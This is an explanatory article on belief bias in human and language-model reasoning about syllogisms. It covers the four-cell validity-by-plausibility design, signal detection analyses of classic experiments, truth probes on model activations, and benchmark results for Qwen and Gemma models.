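# Belief bias in language models and whether truth probes detect validity or plausibility

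## Validity, truth and plausibility, and how a model's internal states are read

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and researchers have more recently found it in large language models. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" sounds right because the conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, even though its false conclusion makes it sound wrong.

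A similar confusion can affect the tools researchers use to read a model's internal states. A classifier trained on those states to detect true statements may instead respond to how believable a statement is. Even if it does respond to truth, its output does not show whether the statement follows from any premises.

### What makes an argument valid

In each example, the first two statements are the premises, the claims offered in support, and the third is the conclusion. Both arguments are syllogisms, which means they draw a conclusion from two premises using three terms and words such as "all", "some", "no" and "not". One term ("things that need water" in the roses example) appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Aristotle worked through the possible pairs of premises and showed which of them yield a conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*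 (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses a modern count of 64 kinds of premise pair, 27 of which yield a conclusion. The count assumes that every term has at least one member. For example, "all labradors are canines" and "all labradors are dogs" guarantee that some dogs are canines only if there are labradors.

*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The form is what remains when letters replace the subject matter. The whale argument has the form "all A are B; all C are A; therefore all C are B". This is valid because if the Cs lie inside the As and the As lie inside the Bs, the Cs must lie inside the Bs, whatever the letters stand for. The rose argument has the form "all A are B; all C are B; therefore all C are A", which is invalid because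 the As and the Cs can both lie inside the Bs without overlapping.

The standard way to show that an argument is invalid is to find another of the same form with clearly true premises and a clearly false conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) includes a sample syllogism that does this for the roses argument: "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects." Roses are flowers, but the premises of the roses argument give no more reason to think so than these premises give for thinking mice are insects.

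Philosophers disagree about some borderline cases of validity. In "Juan is a bachelor; therefore he is not married", the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, but this is because of what "bachelor" means, and some logicians would say that the argument has an unstated premise. Syllogisms mostly avoid this dispute because their validity depends on logical words such as "all" and "no" rather than on the meanings of the other terms.

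A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. The whale argument is valid but unsound, because not all mammals walk.

### Why a detector of true conclusions cannot check reasoning

Individual statements are true or false, while an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. An argument can be valid or invalid, its premises can be all true or not, and its conclusion can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. Logic rules out only the combination of a valid argument, all true premises and a false conclusion. For example, "All fish are mammals; whales are fish; therefore whales are mammals" is a valid argument with a true conclusion, even though both premises are false.

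A perfect detector of true conclusions would wrongly accept the invalid argument about roses because its conclusion is true, and wrongly reject the valid argument about whales because its conclusion is false. It could legitimately be used to judge validity only when the premises are known to be true, because a false conclusion then proves that the reasoning went wrong. Even then, it would miss every invalid argument with a true conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn’t Always True* reports that people, too, are fooled most easily by invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

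Researchers therefore use a four-cell design to find out whether a judge is responding to validity or plausibility. The test set includes both valid and invalid arguments, and some of each kind have plausible conclusions while others have implausible ones. The examples below come from Poddar and colleagues.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible conclusion** | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers | All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers |
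| **Implausible conclusion** | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects |

With 100 arguments, 25 in each cell, a judge who goes by plausibility alone gets every argument right in the two cells where validity and plausibility agree (the robins and the mice) and every argument wrong in the two where they conflict (the roses and the whales). That judge scores 50 out of 100, the same as guessing. A judge who answers "valid" to everything also scores 50, but gets every argument in the left column right and every argument in the right column wrong. The two judges have the same overall accuracy, so telling them apart requires looking at the four cells separately. Signal detection theory makes this distinction precise by measuring separately how well a judge discriminates and how readily the judge says "yes".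 A common measure of belief bias, which Poddar and colleagues use, is accuracy where validity and plausibility agree minus accuracy where they conflict. It is 100 percentage points for the judge who goes by plausibility and zero for the judge who always says "valid".

The balance between the cells matters. If 40 of the 100 arguments were like the robins, 40 like the mice, and 10 each like the roses and the whales, the judge who goes by plausibility would score 80 per cent without any grasp of logic.

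### Plausible is not the same as true

Plausibility, which psychologists also call "believability", is how believable a statement is given background knowledge. It comes in degrees and varies between people. A statement's plausibility can differ from its truth. For example, Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun, but most people who hear this for the first time suspect a mistake. The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is false, but it is familiar and sounds right to many people.

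Much of the research on reasoning treats truth and plausibility as the same thing. Poddar and colleagues call a syllogism believable if its conclusion is true, although they also describe the label as a matter of intuitive plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility can be a matter of degree, but count a statement as plausible if it is true. This does little harm with statements about robins and whales, because nearly everyone knows the facts. However, experiments on such material cannot separate plausibility from truth, even though they can separate validity from plausibility.

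A language model also assigns each piece of text a probability given what came before, which is easy to mistake for truth or plausibility. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured how this probability relates to truth in LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most probable is France, even though few people would find the resulting sentence plausible. A signal that seems to mark truth could therefore be tracking truth, plausibility or the probability of the text.

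### Activations, and why anyone reads them

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, a layer typically has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already there. Leaving out some technical steps, the update for layer *l* is

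x(*l* + 1) = x(*l*) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The model computes a vector for every token at every layer. These vectors are called activations, and the model uses the one from the last layer to predict the next token. Qwen2.5-32B, a model that recurs in this research, has 64 layers, so researchers can examine 64 activations for each token.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of two large models from their activations well before those answers appeared in the chain of thought, especially on easier questions. Monitoring activations also takes little extra compute, because the model already produces them, and Google DeepMind uses this method to catch misuse of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready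 Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

### Probes, with an example in two dimensions

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, leave the model unchanged, and train the probe to predict the labels. A truth probe is trained with the labels "true" and "false". A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the example by whether the total is above or below a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), a large body of evidence indicates that models represent many features as directions of this kind, which is why linear probes often work. Some features need a more complicated description.

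Real activations have thousands of dimensions. Imagine a model in which they have two, so that every statement is a point on graph paper. Four true statements fall at (1, 4), (3, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 5), and four false ones at (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The true points average (2, 4) and the false ones (0, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 4), the difference-in-means vector:

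v = mean of the true activations − mean of the false activations.

The score of a statement at (x, y) is then 2x + 4y. The true statements score 18, 22, 16 and 24, and the false ones score −2, 2, −4 and 4. The point midway between the two averages scores 10, and a threshold of 10 classifies all eight statements correctly.

Suppose that the first coordinate tracks truth and the second tracks plausibility, and that every true statement in the training set was plausible and every false one implausible. The surprising fact about Venus might land at (3, 0), where it scores 6 and the probe labels it false. The myth about the brain might land at (0, 5), where it scores 20 and the probe labels it true. Nothing in the training data favored the first coordinate, and the probe gives more weight to the second because the two classes lie further apart there.

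Researchers often report a probe's performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *LxCIM* (2025) interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5, and no threshold has to be chosen. The toy probe has an AUROC of 1 on the eight training statements. Adding the Venus and brain statements brings the number of true-false pairs to 25. The probe ranks 22 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88. That score would look respectable in a results table, but the probe fails on both of the statements that could have shown whether it was tracking truth.

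Difference-in-means is one of several ways to build a probe. The usual alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the weights to fit the labels as closely as it can. Marks and Tegmark point out that on cleanly separable data it converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which may not be the direction in which the model represents the feature. In their tests, difference-in-means probes generalised about as well as the others and found directions that had more influence on the model's output.

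The source of the labels also matters. Bertolazzi and colleagues sort examples by the model's own answers, so their validity vector separates examples the model calls valid from those it calls invalid, even when the model is wrong.

### From reading to steering

A probe's success shows that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it, which Zhang and colleagues list among the main limitations of the method. Researchers test for use by intervening, for example by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and watching how the output changes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes this vector from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as one representing love and one representing hate. It subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer, then adds the difference at that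 layer when the model processes new text. Researchers can also steer with a difference-in-means vector.

In the toy model, adding (2, 4) to a false statement at (0, 0) moves it to the middle of the true cluster. If the model then labels the statement true, the direction has a causal effect on its answers. But the addition changes both coordinates at once, so truth, plausibility or both together could have caused the new answer.

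Steering can also fail. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism about the method gave way to evidence that it works unevenly, and explores the idea that success depends on how cleanly the two sets of examples separate in the activations. If a vector changes nothing, the examples may have been poorly chosen, so the failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

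## Belief bias in people

Psychologists have reported belief bias since the 1920s, but much of the early evidence was weak. Some studies used badly worded problems, and others could not rule out that people had misread the premises. For example, someone who takes "all A are B" to also mean "all B are A" can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tried to remove these flaws in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, and their experiments made the four-cell design standard.

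### The 1983 experiments

Evans and colleagues used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some C are B". Both forms keep their meaning when their terms are swapped, so reading a premise backwards doesn't affect whether the argument is valid. One valid argument had the premises "no cigarettes are inexpensive" and "some addictive things are inexpensive", and the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another valid argument with an implausible conclusion, "some cigarettes are not addictive". A separate group rated the believability of the two conclusions at 6.25 and 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 7. To make the invalid arguments, the experimenters kept the premises and swapped the terms of the conclusion.

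In the first experiment, 24 students each judged one argument from each cell, with the premises embedded in a short passage like a newspaper article. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether the passages or the request to explain answers had caused the bias. Some students saw the premises alone and some gave no explanation, but the results barely changed. In the third, with 32 students, the instructions stressed that "yes" meant the conclusion followed logically from the passage and nothing else. The bias persisted, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain it.

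The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Average, weighted by participants | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Later accounts often quote the bottom row, which shows three effects. Students accepted 72.5 per cent of valid conclusions and 40.5 per cent of invalid ones, so the effect of logic was 32 percentage points. They accepted 80 per cent of plausible conclusions and 33 per cent of implausible ones, so the effect of belief was larger, at 47 points. Logic and belief also interacted, in that validity raised acceptance by 46 points when the conclusion was implausible but by only 18 when it was plausible.

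When the cells are equal in size, the effect of belief equals the common measure of belief bias. Here students were right 89.5 per cent of the time when validity and plausibility agreed and 42.5 per cent when they conflicted.

Students may have been reacting to implausible premises as well as implausible conclusions, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, reduced this problem by putting a nonsense word in both premises, so that participants had no prior beliefs about them, as in "No beers are krabbers; some krabbers are drinks; therefore some drinks are not beers." Participants still accepted more plausible conclusions than implausible ones, but the difference was about 16 points, a third of the 1983 figure. The materials differed in other ways too, so the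 premises may not account for the whole reduction.

Outside the laboratory, it is often sensible to doubt an argument because its conclusion seems false, since a false conclusion shows that something is wrong with the premises or the reasoning. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues point out in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that probabilistic theories of reasoning don't need to set logic against belief. In belief bias experiments, however, researchers ask people to take the premises as given, and a conclusion's plausibility then has no bearing on whether it follows.

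### Explanations of the interaction

Most theories of belief bias try to explain why validity matters less when the conclusion is plausible. According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept plausible conclusions without checking them and examine the logic only when a conclusion seems wrong. If so, validity should not affect how often people accept plausible conclusions. That was true in the first experiment, where students accepted 92 per cent of them whether or not they were valid, but not in the other two.

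Evans and colleagues also recorded students thinking aloud. If selective scrutiny were right, students should have consulted the premises much more often when the conclusion was implausible. But the share who mentioned only the conclusion fell only from 43 per cent for plausible conclusions to 38 per cent for implausible ones, too little to explain the interaction. On about a quarter of occasions, students worked from the premises towards the conclusion, and even then they accepted 54 per cent of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

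In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that people were slower and less accurate when validity and plausibility conflicted. If people check an argument's logic only when its conclusion is implausible, as the selective scrutiny account holds, they would not notice the conflict in an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion. The account can therefore explain the delay only if it comes entirely from valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

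Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare selective scrutiny with the idea that people misinterpret logical necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. In the 1983 experiments, the premises allowed the invalid conclusions to be true but did not guarantee them. Someone who doesn't realise that a valid conclusion must be guaranteed may think the premises leave the matter open and fall back on belief. This would produce a strong bias on such invalid arguments, but it does not explain why plausibility also raised acceptance of valid arguments by 33 points.

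According to the mental-models account, people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true. Suppose an invalid argument has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. A person might picture some cheap cigarettes and some expensive, addictive whisky. The conclusion is true in that situation, and because it is also plausible, the person stops looking. But the premises also allow a situation in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and the conclusion is then false. People who find a conclusion implausible are more likely to keep looking for such a counterexample until they find one.

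If this is right, plausibility should matter less when the premises allow only one situation, because there are no alternatives to overlook. Several studies have found less belief bias on such problems, though Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, note that the evidence is not always consistent. The account also can't by itself explain the bias on valid arguments, which have no counterexamples. According to selective processing theory, a later proposal, plausibility first inclines people towards an answer and then guides their search, so that they try to confirm a plausible conclusion and to find a counterexample to an implausible one.

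Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower thinking that relies on working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. In the version that Trippas, Thompson and Handley call default-interventionist, belief supplies a quick answer, which slower logical reasoning may then override. Belief bias occurs when the override fails, so it should grow when people have little time or mental capacity to spare. This version also implies that an argument's logic should hardly affect judgments of whether its conclusion is believable, because people can make those judgments using the quick answer from belief.

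### Separating sensitivity from criterion

In most of these accounts, the interaction means that people reason better about implausible conclusions. But acceptance rates also depend on how readily people say "valid". Signal detection theory, long used in research on perception and memory, measures this readiness separately from how well they reason.

Suppose every argument gives a person an impression of its strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so the strengths of valid and invalid arguments form two overlapping bell curves. The person sets a cutoff, called the criterion, and says "valid" whenever an argument's strength exceeds it. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of valid arguments the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of invalid arguments accepted.

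The next step converts these proportions into distances. The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a given proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the center. Thus z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If a person accepts 84 per cent of valid arguments, the criterion must lie one standard deviation below the center of the valid curve. In the same way, z(F) gives the distance from the criterion to the center of the invalid curve. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the two centers, which is the person's sensitivity:

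d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell valid from invalid arguments. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means the person says "valid" readily, and a positive c means the person is reluctant to say so. Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread.

Applied to the averages from the 1983 experiments, they give:

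| Conclusion | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.227 | 0.553 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Implausible | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.151 | −1.282 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

People's criterion for judging an argument valid is about one and a half standard deviations more lenient when the conclusion is plausible than when it is implausible. Their sensitivity to validity is also about twice as high when the conclusion is implausible.

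Such averages can mislead, however. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) describe two people who each have a d′ of 1. The cautious one accepts 31 per cent of valid arguments and 7 per cent of invalid ones, while the lenient one accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Calculating d′ from their average rates gives only 0.76. If people's criteria vary more for plausible conclusions than for implausible ones, averaging alone could make sensitivity appear to differ between the two. Students in the 1983 experiments judged at most two arguments per cell, too few to calculate a reliable d′ for each person.

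### Is belief bias only a shift in criterion?

In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that plausibility changes only the criterion. They objected to the usual measure of the interaction, which subtracts false-alarm rates from hit rates and compares the results for plausible and implausible conclusions. That measure can show a difference in reasoning where there is none. For example, a person might have a d′ of 1 for both kinds of conclusion, but a c of −1 for plausible conclusions and 0 for implausible ones. That person would accept 93 per cent of valid and 69 per cent of invalid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, a difference of 24 points. When it is implausible, the rates would be 69 and 31 per cent, a difference of 38 points. The person would seem to reason better about implausible conclusions even though only the criterion differs, and collecting more data would make this false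 result look more certain.

To test their claim, Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the hit and false-alarm rates for a strict criterion, and including less confident ones gives the rates for more lenient criteria. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates produces a receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The usual interaction measure assumes that these points fall on a straight line, but they fell on a curve. The points for plausible and implausible conclusions lay on roughly the same curve, as expected if sensitivity is the same for both and the criterion differs.

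Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, recount the dispute that followed. Klauer and colleagues had proposed a model in which people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess, and had concluded that plausibility affects both reasoning and guessing. Klauer and Kellen then showed that a revised version of this model could also produce curved plots. The revised model fitted the data better than signal detection theory and still implied that plausibility affects reasoning. Dube and colleagues replied with simulations suggesting that it fitted better only because it was more flexible.

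Later experiments suggested that the effect of plausibility depends on the problem and the person. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that plausibility affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. It also affected sensitivity in people with higher cognitive ability, but mainly shifted the criterion in people with lower ability. In their 2014 study, 76 students judged 64 syllogisms each, enough to estimate each student's sensitivity. They measured sensitivity with a version of d′ that allows the two curves to have different spreads. It averaged 0.57 for plausible conclusions and 0.76 for implausible ones, a small but statistically reliable difference. The criterion shifted much more, from −0.62 for plausible conclusions to 0.14 for implausible ones.

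In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants saw two syllogisms side by side and had to choose the valid one, so a general tendency to answer "valid" could not influence the result. Plausibility had no detectable effect. But when participants could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged implausible conclusions more accurately, as the older theories predict.

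The 2018 meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants and modelled differences between people and between argument forms. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for plausible conclusions and 0.67 for implausible ones, and the data favored a difference very close to zero. That supports Dube and colleagues, but an average can hide opposite effects. One of the studies had given participants three trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Among the 111 people who got at least one right, sensitivity (d′) was 0.91 for plausible conclusions and 1.38 for implausible ones. Among the 71 who got none right, it was 0.55 and 0.49. The better reasoners therefore behaved as the mental-models account predicts, while the others were poor at telling valid arguments from invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was plausible.

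Even where sensitivity is constant, a shift in criterion is only one explanation. Plausible conclusions might instead make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, moving both bell curves by the same amount without moving the criterion. Both explanations would produce the same acceptance rates, so "valid" and "invalid" answers alone cannot distinguish them.

Stephens and colleagues tested whether people accept plausible conclusions more often because the arguments seem stronger or because they set a more lenient criterion for them. They showed one group only plausible conclusions and another only implausible ones. They reasoned that if plausible arguments merely seem stronger, each group should adjust its criterion to the arguments it sees, and the bias should disappear. But the first group accepted 82 per cent of valid arguments and 58 per cent of invalid ones, compared with 75 and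 34 per cent in the second. The researchers concluded that people set a more lenient criterion for plausible conclusions, and defended the same view in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019). Their inference depends on each group adjusting its criterion, but both groups first practised on the same kind of abstract problems. If they kept the criterion they had used in practice, they could have accepted plausible arguments more often because those arguments seemed stronger.

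The result also depends on how sensitivity is measured. Their model, which uses the confidence ratings, showed no difference in sensitivity between the groups, but the simple formula for d′ gives 0.71 for plausible conclusions and 1.09 for implausible ones.

### When logic disturbs judgments of plausibility

In *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011) asked people in five experiments to judge either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Validity affected judgments of believability more than believability affected judgments of validity. In the later experiments, judgments of believability also took longer than judgments of validity. Both results go against the idea that belief supplies a quick default answer, because people should then be able to judge believability first and ignore the argument.

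In a follow-up by Trippas, Thompson and Handley, participants read "If a child is happy, then it cries", followed by "Suppose a child is happy. Does it follow that the child cries?" On some trials they could answer "valid" or "invalid", and on others "believable" or "unbelievable". The conclusion is valid but not believable, so the right answer depends on which pair appears. Participants judged believability correctly 93 per cent of the time when validity and believability agreed, but only 63 per cent when they conflicted. For validity, the figures were 97 and 73 per cent.

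The researchers infer that people process logic and belief in parallel and that the simpler judgment interferes more with the harder one. The logic in the happy-child example is very simple. With a harder form of argument, "if p then q; not q; therefore not p", conflict between logic and belief lowered accuracy by 24 points for believability judgments and 17 points for validity judgments, a difference that was not statistically reliable. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* also argues for parallel processing, based on how long people look at the parts of a syllogism.

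Two features of the follow-up complicate the comparison. The question "Does it follow?" appeared on every trial, which may have prompted people to think about logic even when they had to judge believability. And the claim that conflict harms one judgment more than the other rests on a difference between differences, a kind of measure that Dube and colleagues criticised. In the happy-child type of problem, conflict reduced correct judgments of believability by 30 percentage points and of validity by 24. Converting these rates to z scores reverses the order, with drops of 1.14 for believability and 1.27 for validity. On either scale, though, an argument's logic substantially disturbed judgments of whether its conclusion was believable, which the default-interventionist account did not predict.

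## Belief bias in the answers of language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up people's reasoning errors along with their knowledge. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* by giving people and models the same problems. They looked for content effects, the best studied of which is belief bias. A content effect is any influence of subject matter on a judgment that should depend only on logical form.

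### An early comparison with people

The work appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. Later versions cover five models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. All are now several generations old. The researchers wrote new problems because the classic ones might have been in the models' training data.

The easiest of the three tasks gave the start of an inference, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and two possible endings. The correct ending in this example, "seas are smaller than puddles", is false in the real world. People and models did well on this task, and plausibility had no statistically detectable effect on their accuracy. However, the models' confidence was lower when the correct ending was implausible.

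Syllogisms were harder, and both people and all five models judged validity more accurately when it agreed with plausibility than when the two conflicted. The main cause was a tendency to accept plausible conclusions whether or not they followed. In people and three of the models, validity also affected answers more when the conclusion was implausible, an interaction that Evans and colleagues had found in 1983. The other two models, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, answered mostly by content and did not show this interaction. Models also tended to fail on the same syllogisms as people, even among syllogisms with the same validity and plausibility, and were less confident on those that people took longer to answer.

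The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. The task is easier when the rule describes a familiar situation, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Lampinen and colleagues found this advantage in people and in three of the models, and weaker signs of it in the other two. The models generally did better than people, most of whom performed no better than chance.

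The results on syllogisms depended partly on how the researchers determined a model's answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Lampinen and colleagues corrected these probabilities for how likely each answer was before the model was given the problem. Without the correction, several models called every argument valid, so their answers showed no belief bias but also did not distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. The other models showed content effects with or without the correction.

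Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for these effects. Models may copy the mistakes that people make in writing, or they may learn to favor plausible conclusions because most text is believable, so plausibility helps them predict it. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a more specific version of the second idea. Valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, so a model's training data rarely contains valid arguments for false conclusions. Testing these explanations would require changing the training data, which neither group did.

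### A test with 1,280 syllogisms

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a larger test from the 64 kinds of premise pair. They filled each one with ten sets of three related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each, which makes 1,280 syllogisms. A plausible version might conclude that some dogs are canines, and an implausible one that some dogs are cats. A conclusion follows from 27 of the premise pairs, so about 42 per cent of the arguments are valid. All the invalid arguments use the other 37 pairs, from which nothing follows. The test is less demanding in this respect than the 1983 experiments, in which the same premises supported one conclusion but not its reverse.

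The researchers tested ten models on 384 of these syllogisms. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Google's Gemma 3 family, and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In one condition, the researchers prompted the models to reply only "valid" or "invalid", and in the other, to reason step by step before answering.

The score for belief bias, CE (short for "content effect"), combines two differences in accuracy:

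Δv+ = accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions

Δv− = accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions

CE = ½(Δv+ + Δv−).

A judge who relies on plausibility alone has a CE of 1. If plausibility makes no difference, CE is 0. A negative value means the judge is biased against plausible conclusions. The 47-point effect of belief in the 1983 experiments corresponds to a CE of 0.47.

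When the models answered directly, all of them had a positive CE, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. The three Qwen2.5 models had the highest scores, all above 0.34, and no other model exceeded 0.22. Model size was a poor predictor of CE, since Qwen3-4B scored 0.194 and Qwen2.5-32B, with eight times as many parameters, scored 0.348. Rewording the prompt had little effect on these scores.

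The table gives the percentage of conclusions accepted in each cell, with the students of 1983 for comparison.

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1983 | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 100 | 29 | 19 | 7 | 0.418 |

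The students' most common mistake was accepting invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B seldom made this mistake. Its high CE comes mostly from rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions. It accepted only 29% of those arguments.

Those arguments also have at least one false premise. One is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." A model may reject it because of the first premise as much as the conclusion. Stephens and colleagues reduced this problem in experiments on people by using nonsense words in the premises, but Bertolazzi and colleagues used real words throughout.

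### Criterion and sensitivity in two models

CE measures how much plausibility changes a model's answers, but it does not distinguish changes in the model's sensitivity (d′) from changes in its criterion (c). Bertolazzi and colleagues do not separate the two, but the formulas used above for the 1983 data also work on their results.

One adjustment is necessary. Both models accepted all 75 valid arguments with plausible conclusions, and z(1) is infinite. A standard correction adds a half to the number of acceptances in every cell and one to the number of arguments, so that 75 out of 75 becomes 75.5 out of 76, or 0.993. For direct answers, this gives:

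| Model | Conclusion | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plausible | 0.993 | 0.326 | 2.93 | −1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Implausible | 0.608 | 0.024 | 2.25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plausible | 0.993 | 0.194 | 3.34 | −0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Implausible | 0.290 | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, the main effect is on the criterion, which moves by almost 1.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 in the students. The model has a lower CE than the students only because it is much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, so fewer arguments fall in the range where the criterion decides the answer. Its sensitivity is also 0.68 lower for implausible conclusions, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

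Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar shift in criterion, but its sensitivity is also 2.4 lower when the conclusion is implausible, a drop of about four times its standard error. It separates valid from invalid arguments very well when the conclusion is plausible and poorly when it is not. In people, by contrast, sensitivity is either the same for both kinds of conclusion or higher for implausible ones. The idea that an implausible conclusion prompts a closer look at the logic cannot explain the model's answers. The false premises might explain them, since a model that tends to reject any argument containing a false statement would go wrong mainly on valid arguments for implausible conclusions.

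These figures assume that the two bell curves have equal spread, which the answers alone cannot confirm. The values for plausible conclusions also depend heavily on the cell where both models answered all 75 arguments correctly. If each model had missed one of them, d′ would fall to 2.5 for Qwen2.5-32B, which would remove most of its difference in sensitivity, and to 2.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, which would still leave a gap of 2.

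A person may judge the same argument differently on different days, but these two models always gave their most probable answer, so the spread of their curves reflects differences between syllogisms. Researchers could check the shape of the curves by using the probability a model assigns to "valid" in place of the confidence ratings that people give. As with people, researchers cannot tell from a shift in c whether the criterion moved or the curves did.

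### Chain of thought

When the models reasoned before answering, CE ranged from −0.006 to 0.147, and nine of the ten models scored below 0.11. Accuracy rose in every model. CE fell in every model except Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.063 without chain of thought and 0.064 with it, although its accuracy rose from 91 to 96 per cent. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, mostly answered directly under some wordings of the instruction to reason. Averaged over three wordings, the CE of Qwen2.5-7B in this condition was 0.226.

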